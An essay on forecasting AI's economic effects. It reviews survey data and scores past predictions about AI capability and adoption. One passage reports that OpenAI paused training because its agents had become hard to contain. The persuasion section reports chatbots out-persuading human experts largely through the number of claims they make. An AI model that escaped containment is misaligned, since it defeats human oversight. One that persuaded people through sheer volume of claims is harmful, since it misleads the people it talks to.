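*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of this kind between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people,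 regardless of how many people use it. Participants had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. Their median forecasts for annual growth in American output from 2025 to 2029 were 2.0 per cent under slow progress, 2.6 per cent under moderate progress and 3.3 per cent under rapid progress. The table compares the four groups' average probabilities and median growth forecasts, all in per cent.

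| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth overall, 2025–29 | Growth if progress is rapid, 2025–29 | Growth if progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI specialists | 62 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 55 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Public | 59 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Technologists and economists make almost identical overall forecasts. *AI's phony war?*, an article in Faster, Please!, argues that the divide between the two groups mostly vanishes once both have to make forecasts, "except where it matters most". In this study, their forecasts differ most for the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly.

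The economists usually attributed modest growth to slow diffusion. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, they pointed out that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and personal computers spread. They also forecast the use of generative AI, which assisted with an estimated 3 per cent of American work hours in 2024. The median economist expected 10 per cent in 2030, or 24 per cent if progress was rapid. So even if AI could outdo people at most tasks by 2030, these economists expect it to play no part in about three quarters of work hours. A survey can check these forecasts, which are much more precise than a prediction that diffusion will take decades.

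The economists' overall growth forecast depends heavily on what they believe rapid AI progress would do to the economy. If we weight their three growth forecasts by their probabilities, we get 2.5 per cent, the same as their overall forecast. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent, and shrinking the other two in proportion, gives only 2.8 per cent. If the chance stays at 14 per cent but rapid progress means growth of 15 per cent a year, the overall forecast becomes 4.1 per cent. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute use that 15 per cent figure in an extreme scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Their scenario therefore assumes fast adoption as well as great capability.

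Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. About 84 per cent was uncertainty within each person's own forecasts. The other 16 per cent was disagreement between people, nearly all of it about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress. Only 0.3 per cent of the total came from disagreement over how likely each level was. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, contrary to Cunningham's earlier argument that the dispute is "about the AI, not about the economics".

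This is good evidence about these economists but weaker evidence about the wider dispute. The 0.3 per cent is small partly because the economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. The most sceptical quarter gave rapid progress a chance of 7 per cent or less, and the most confident quarter 20 per cent or more. A difference of 13 points changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points if rapid progress adds one point to growth, but by more than 1.6 points if it brings growth of 15 per cent. Disagreement about capability would therefore matter a great deal among people who expect rapid progress to bring growth that high.

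The scenarios also combine programming, creative work and robotics. Two people who imagine rapid progress may have different machines in mind, and the researchers would then count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because participants who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics. They also admit that the survey displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. Although the institute's summary refers to "69 leading economists", only two came from the group the researchers had recruited as well known.

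Economic growth will be a weak test of AI progress even in 2030, and tests of what AI can do are far better. The economists' growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.36 percentage points if progress is slow or moderate, and 1.98 if it is rapid. If we treat these forecasts as bell curves centred on about 2.4 and 3.4 per cent, average growth of 2.5 per cent would be only 1.6 times as likely without rapid progress as with it. Someone who began by giving rapid progress a 14 per cent chance should then lower it only to about 9 per cent. Average growth of 5 per cent would raise the chance to about a third.

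### Observations that could separate the views by 2030

The next table lists eight observations that someone could make by the end of 2030. A dagger (†) marks an expectation that follows from a view's premises but that its holders have not stated in this form.

| Observation | Domain view | Slow-diffusion view | Missing-capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics problems that a panel chose in advance | AI solves far more than teams of specialists† | Either result fits | AI does very well, because computers can check proofs |
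| Finished output per worker in low-friction occupations, such as freelance programming | Rises sharply† | Rises moderately, and most at new firms† | Rises sharply only where tasks are short and easy to check† |
| Time from matching professionals in a test to assisting with half of an occupation's work hours | Short in software, no claim elsewhere† | Most occupations have not got there by 2030† | Long at first, but short once AI learns on the job† |
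| Whole projects in fields without automatic checkers, such as legal strategy | No claim† | AI does the parts people can specify, and people do the rest | AI stays behind professionals until it learns on the job† |
| Geopolitical forecasting against trained teams | No claim† | AI has no meaningful lead | No claim† |
| Use after an insurer or regulator removes a barrier, with the same models | Rises in the strongest fields† | Rises clearly† | Hardly changes† |
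| Use after AI begins to learn on the job, with the same rules | No claim† | Rises slowly | Rises very quickly |
| American labour productivity growth from 2027 to 2030 | No claim† | Stays near its historical rate† | Stays near its historical rate unless the missing abilities arrive early† |

The domain view makes few economic predictions, so even if it is right about mathematics, we may learn very little from it about jobs. We can best distinguish slow diffusion from missing abilities using the two observations in which only one obstacle changes.

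Freelance programmers need nobody's permission to use AI, and their clients pay for finished work. If each were completing only 20 per cent more projects in 2030, it would be hard to blame regulators or cautious managers for the small gain. The test must count projects that clients accept, not lines of code.

To measure the time from benchmark parity to wide use, we need to define both. Parity could be the point when experts in a blind comparison rate AI's work as at least as good as a professional's half the time. Wide use could be the point when AI assists with half of that occupation's work hours in a named survey. Many occupations that reach parity will still not have reached wide use by 2030. Researchers should record one that reached parity in 2026 as "at least four years", because leaving out such cases would keep only the fastest ones and make diffusion look quick.

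In fields without automatic checkers, the slow-diffusion view needs to be stated more precisely. In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan expects AI to do every task that people can specify precisely. But whenever AI fails at a task, someone can say afterwards that it wasn't specified properly. Both sides should therefore list the tasks and sort them into specified and unspecified before the test.

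One good test, which Narayanan suggested to Cotra, is whether an AI can draft an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. The lawyer has to discover what the case is about, so the work is not fully specified at the start. Experienced litigators could judge the complaints without knowing who or what wrote them. Narayanan would be most convinced if developers had built the system mostly in a laboratory, with little practice on real clients. Success would count against both his speed limit and the idea that AI must learn such work on the job.

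### How a fair test can still mislead

Someone who makes twenty guesses at even odds will get about ten right, and can seem accurate by reporting only those ten. Publishing the whole list beforehand and scoring every prediction prevents this. It also helps if rivals answer the same questions, as Karger's participants did, because otherwise a cautious forecaster can get a better Brier score by choosing easier questions.

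Definitions of AGI vary too. Alexander defines it as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, while *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* requires AI that can cheaply replace people in over 95 per cent of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. A system with no robots might meet the first definition and fall far short of the second. Narayanan and Kapoor think we may not know whether someone has built AGI even after it happens. That is a good reason to score predictions on specific tests rather than on whether AGI has arrived.

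A test that compares AI with people who use AI must specify which tools the people may use. Better AI can improve both sides, so a machine could improve enormously without ever outperforming the people it is compared with.

The word "normal" can also be stretched to fit very different outcomes. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the broad automation Narayanan expects would be highly abnormal. Critics can also change the claim being tested. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the real question is whether AI might transform "what it means to be human". That question may be more important, but we can't measure such a transformation as we can measure changes in the labour market.

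Predictions that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together raise a probability of 50 per cent to 96 per cent. If all three happened only because automated research took off, they are nearly one observation, and the probability should be closer to 75 per cent. Likewise, if the Brier scores on ten questions have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, their average is about as noisy as that of 1.2 independent scores. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something like this about their own view, since they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A fair test should therefore cover different industries and countries, and include some questions that don't depend on recursive self-improvement.

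Forecasters may also have money at stake. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment commentator Klement suspects that the AI specialists in Karger's study expected more growth partly because of "talking your own book", or making forecasts that serve one's financial interests. That is possible for the late 2040s, when the specialists expected 5.3 per cent growth after rapid progress and the superforecasters expected 4.0. But both groups expected 3.7 per cent for 2025 to 2029, and nearly half the specialists worked in policy rather than industry. Sceptics have financial interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, are turning their framework into a book. A financial interest doesn't show that a prediction is wrong, but it is a reason to insist on predictions that can be scored.

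The hardest problem is that people act on what they expect. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, and the Associated Press reported in September that it had paused training of its latest models. A prediction that OpenAI would release a much stronger model by the end of the year could fail because of a pause, even if the company was able to build the model. That failure would be poor evidence that progress had slowed for technical reasons.

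It is better to forecast both AI progress and whether a leading company will pause training, and to score both forecasts, than to cancel the progress question if a company pauses, for example for more than a month. OpenAI paused because its agents had become hard to contain, so cancelling would remove some of the cases in which AI was most capable and bias the results towards slow progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has a similar complication, because they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Narayanan's slides advise policymakers to promote diffusion. If governments followed this advice and it worked, AI would spread faster than forecast. A forecaster who also recommends policy should give one probability assuming current policy and another assuming the recommended policy.

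## How earlier predictions turned out

By December 2026, a number of dated predictions about AI had come due. The results are more mixed than the common summary that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve and overestimated how quickly its effects would appear. Some of the best-known predictions are still open.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two of the clearest predictions in their April 2025 Knight Columbia essay. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools", at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They thought people were already close to the irreducible error in both fields.

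Both predictions concern capability, and neither has a deadline, so one clear failure would refute them but no run of successes could confirm them. The wording also leaves room for dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor weren't sure how much allowance to make for "well-known but minor human limitations", such as limited patience in persuasion, or poor calibration in forecasting. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.)

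### Forecasting world events

Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, holds a tournament called the Metaculus Cup each season. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether any EU country would restrict data centres. Metaculus gave the most points to those who were closest to the truth for longest. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

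Other forecasters had not expected this. In July, Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning that Cup. In the spring, people had taken the top two places and an AI had come third.

The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. If half the serious contenders were bots and all contenders were equally good, bots would take the first two places about a quarter of the time and at least three of the first five half the time. The human entrants also may not be the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to stringent contests.

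How impressive a bot's rank is also depends on whom it is compared with. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus' own simple bots finished 33rd in a field of 1,130 people. Only 54 of those people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those 54.

The prediction stresses teams, but the Cup ranks individual entrants. Metaculus has run a closer test, in which a team of its Pro forecasters, who have some of the best records on the site, answers the same questions as a team of the best bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, the bots lost in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, although the 8.9-point gap could be chance. In a later round, ten Pros faced the ten best bots on 99 questions about events in the first five months of 2026. The Pros won again, but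 by much less, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Newer bots might win the next round.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test comparing the two. But FRI last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, as it acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the people in that sample had worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do consistently better. The company has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but its objection is relevant here because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about teams.

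Another problem with the claim of parity is that the superforecasters' median and the leading AI system may score similarly partly because both stay near the market price. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants can see the current price. Dominus (2026) examined 527 entrants in *The copier line* and found that none had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and the leading AI system came closest.

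The first prediction still stands as written. AI has beaten trained individuals in one tournament, but nobody has shown it beating a team of them by a meaningful margin. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on LessWrong describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, only "soon-to-be" is defensible, and whether it is right will be clear from results over the next year or two.

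Daniel Reeves, who studied prediction markets in 2010, doubts that AI's skill at forecasting will tell us much about AI in general. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters, but wildly superhuman at most other things. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could be correct about forecasting and still be wrong about how far AI can surpass humans elsewhere.

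Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he estimates how good the best possible AI could be, and admits the estimates are rough. When a market is at 50 per cent, he thinks such an AI would on average give the outcome that happened a probability of between 54 and 62 per cent. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives the true outcome an average probability of c has a Brier score of (1 − c)/2, so this AI would score between 0.23 and 0.19, against 0.25 for the market. Even an improvement of 0.02 might reasonably count as meaningful. But these are the most uncertain questions, and an AI has less room to improve on a market that is already confident and right.

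### Persuading people

There is stronger evidence about the prediction on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that had a neutral chat instead.

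AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than random online workers did, and 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament that had started with 1,154 people. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the proposals, had spent about eight paid hours researching them, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then coached 43 of them for about eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

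The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

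In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This evidence doesn't meet the prediction's original wording. The first three experiments tested opinions, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is barely against anyone's self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor could make this objection without changing their standard. Their 2025 essay had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily and the result is little evidence of whether they could be persuaded to do something dangerous. A direct test would be hard to run ethically, since researchers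 can't try to talk volunteers into serious harm, so the best evidence may eventually come from records of fraud.

Their reason for the prediction has held up less well than the prediction. They thought human persuaders were near the limit of what is possible, yet champions with money at stake were much less persuasive than a chatbot. They also hold that speed is irrelevant in most fields, but here it accounted for most or all of the chatbot's lead. They could answer that slow typing is the sort of minor human limitation they wanted to allow for, but nobody who uses AI to persuade people will slow it down to human speed.

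The effects faded, which matters for forecasts of social impact. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. All the participants had also agreed to sit through the conversation, which most voters and customers would not do.

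### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. A development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take 37 months at the first rate and 32 at the second.

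*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in AI capabilities than occurred, by its forecasters' own account. The delay of 8 to 13 months is small compared with their disagreement with people who expected nothing like the scenario for decades, and they had presented it as the most likely course within a wide range. But the forecasters chose the indicators and did the grading themselves, and they can't yet score the predictions about automated research and superintelligence that made *AI 2027* famous.

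The LessWrong writer Cleo Nardo considers the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* roughly on track and the political ones weaker. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) points out that the scenario had China centralising its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Other political forecasts did better. Reeves credits *AI 2027* with anticipating something like the US government's move to block the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Defense Department also signed contracts with AI companies, though well before the scenario's date for such deals.

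### The share of code written by AI

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

He didn't specify whose code he meant. The forecast was clearly wrong for the world's programmers as a whole. The most charitable reading is that he meant companies like his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its merged code in May 2026. If merged code is the right measure, Anthropic could have been short of 90 per cent eight months after the first deadline, and it was short of "essentially all" two months after the second.

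But in September 2026 Narayanan himself wrote that AI was producing nearly all the code at many companies. For those companies, Amodei's forecast was off by roughly six months to a year. Anyone who ignored it because the deadline was absurd would have been badly unprepared, and so would anyone who took a forecast about how much code AI would write to mean that programmers would soon be unnecessary.

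### The radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten-year deadline passed in late 2026.

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has adopted AI more eagerly than most. It uses over 250 models, mainly in radiology, and according to Prospect it has 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. He has since withdrawn it.

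His remark combined a forecast about capability with advice about jobs, and the advice was bad. A student who took it would have given up a career in which at least one leading employer was hiring heavily. Given Mayo's enthusiasm for AI, reluctance to adopt it is a poor explanation for the hiring. However, Mayo is only one hospital group, and it may have grown for reasons unrelated to radiology, such as attracting patients from elsewhere.

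The capability half of Hinton's prediction is harder to score because he didn't say which parts of a radiologist's work he meant. Hiring figures aren't enough to score it. Radiologists could stay in demand because AI reads some scans badly, because someone must still take responsibility for the diagnosis, or because cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans. In the last two cases, the capability forecast could be right even though the advice based on it was wrong.

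### Forecasters outside the two camps

FRI also surveys a standing panel of experts about AI. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. As a group, these experts belong to neither camp, so their errors are evidence that informed opinion in general has underestimated AI's test scores.

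Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee better forecasts of it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists predict developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. But Alexander believes AI experts have beaten superforecasters on AI.

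On a podcast, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* described that exchange as recent in late 2025. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had likely reached parity. If that result holds up against new human forecasts, Cowen was right and Silver's estimate was about a decade too long.

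Some capability forecasts from the same field expected progress sooner than it came. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) published projections that AI would overtake the combined forecast of its users by April and that of its Pros by mid-2027. In May, the standard models were still slightly behind the users. The miss was small, but it shows that people who extrapolate a trend can predict progress too early as well as too late.

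Metaculus users postponed their forecast for artificial general intelligence while test scores rose sharply. Their median date for the "first general AI system" was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The question also requires physical skill with a robot, so excellent results in mathematics don't necessarily bring the date forward. Nobody can score either forecast yet, but the forecasters evidently decided that their earlier date was too soon.

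### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 predictions are unusually easy to check because she described the tasks and gave each a probability. In each of five fields, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance. She scored the predictions early on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and the table gives her view of each on 13 August.

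| Field | Task with an 80 per cent chance | Status | Task with a 20 per cent chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
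| Game design | Make a crude two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be achieved by the end of the year. By mid-August, three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones had been. That is close to what a well-calibrated forecaster would expect by that point, and perhaps a little ahead.

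Cotra concludes that AI is reaching milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she predicted. Mathematics is well ahead of her predictions, and several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad. Logistics and video are roughly on schedule. Her separate forecast of time horizons on software tasks already looked too conservative in early March.

Her score depends heavily on three unsettled tasks. If the other harder tasks all stay undone, her Brier score will be an excellent 0.04 if AI manages the party and the video and the mathematics paper doesn't count. If AI fails at both and the paper does count, it will be 0.22, worse than the 0.16 she should expect from her own probabilities. The paper is in doubt because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and AI agents have found proofs that might deserve a top journal, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain them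 well enough to write the article.

Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers about the party. One answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. She is more confident about the wedding, because a machine that can organise one could make a lot of money and she would have heard about the first success. She also admits that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

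### Did capability run ahead and impact behind?

The best support for the common summary comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. Nardo finds that its technical predictions held up remarkably well. Kokotajlo expected chatbots that would reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. His social predictions mostly failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and he now says he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown how persuasive AI can be in conversation, so Kokotajlo seems to have misjudged its use and reach more than its ability to persuade.

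Other forecasts fit the summary less well. The next table groups them by the direction of their errors. Some of them are only provisionally settled.

| Subject | Too slow | About right so far | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | FRI's expert panel; Silver on forecasting; Cotra on mathematics and time horizons | Kokotajlo in 2021; Cowen on forecasting; Cotra on logistics and video | *AI 2027* on 2025; Metaculus on AI overtaking its users |
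| Use and effects | Anthropic on its own growth; *AI 2027* on defence contracts | American firms' plans, in late 2025, to use AI within six months | Amodei on code; Hinton on radiologists; Kokotajlo on propaganda |

The direction of a forecast's error depends at least as much on who made it as on its subject. Broad expert panels underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. People who expected rapid change overestimated how fast the effects would follow, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of capability progress as well. Combining the panels' capability forecasts with the second group's impact forecasts makes it look as if forecasters underestimate capability progress and overestimate the speed of its effects, even though different groups made the two errors. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts avoid this problem because he made both kinds, but they are a single case.

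Anthropic's growth is the clearest example of an effect that exceeded its forecast. In May 2026 Clubic reported that, according to Amodei, the company had planned its computing capacity for growth of ten times a year, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eighty times in the first quarter. At that rate they roughly tripled in three months, whereas the company's plan, already an ambitious one, allowed for growth of about 80 per cent.

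However, revenue measures what customers spend, and their spending can rise much faster than their output, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Forecasts could therefore greatly underestimate the growth of AI companies' sales and overestimate the growth of their customers' productivity just as badly in the same year. "Impact" covers both, which is another reason to distrust any summary that treats it as one quantity.

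People selling AI have also been surprised by how slowly it has spread. In early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the spread of AI through the economy had met more resistance than he expected and felt "surprisingly slow", according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. His admission is useful, but nobody can score his earlier expectation as a prediction because he hadn't attached a number to it.

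People who expect slow diffusion have made few near-term forecasts of AI's impact that can be scored. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeated that the large effects will take decades, "not months or years". Less than two years after his essay, growth is ordinary, as he expected, but many of his opponents expected that too. He and Kapoor have made more specific predictions together with members of the other camp. According to *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), they all expect that existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028, and that AI will still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, provided that nobody builds strong artificial general intelligence first. The first prediction is well on its way to coming true. The second will be more informative, because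 both camps could turn out to be wrong.

### What so few cases can show

The dozen or so forecasts in the second table are far from independent. Nearly all depend on how quickly one technology, the large language model, improved between 2022 and 2026, and the forecasters read one another's work. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, twelve forecasts would tell us about as much as two independent ones. A single disappointing generation of models might have made the cautious panels look more accurate than *AI 2027*.

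Well-known forecasts are also a biased sample. People remember Hinton's remark because it failed and Kokotajlo's essay because so much of it came true. Nobody has collected all the forgotten forecasts of 2016 and 2021, so we don't know how many equally confident people did better or worse. FRI's surveys and Cotra's list are better evidence in this respect, because FRI and Cotra fixed the questions before they knew the answers.

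None of the settled forecasts concerns an event without precedent, such as AI research that runs itself or the loss of most office jobs. Kokotajlo succeeded by extending trends already visible in 2021. Nardo thinks AI's course now depends increasingly on politics, where there is no comparable trend to extend. Her example is whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or race.

Sceptics' good record in ordinary years is also weak evidence that they are right about sudden breaks. A sceptic might predict every year that no break will come. If the true chance of a break were 10 per cent a year, the sceptic would still be right five years running 59 per cent of the time. If a break were impossible, five quiet years would be certain, which is only 1.7 times as likely. After five quiet years, someone who began with even odds between the two views should still give the 10 per cent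 view a 37 per cent chance of being right.
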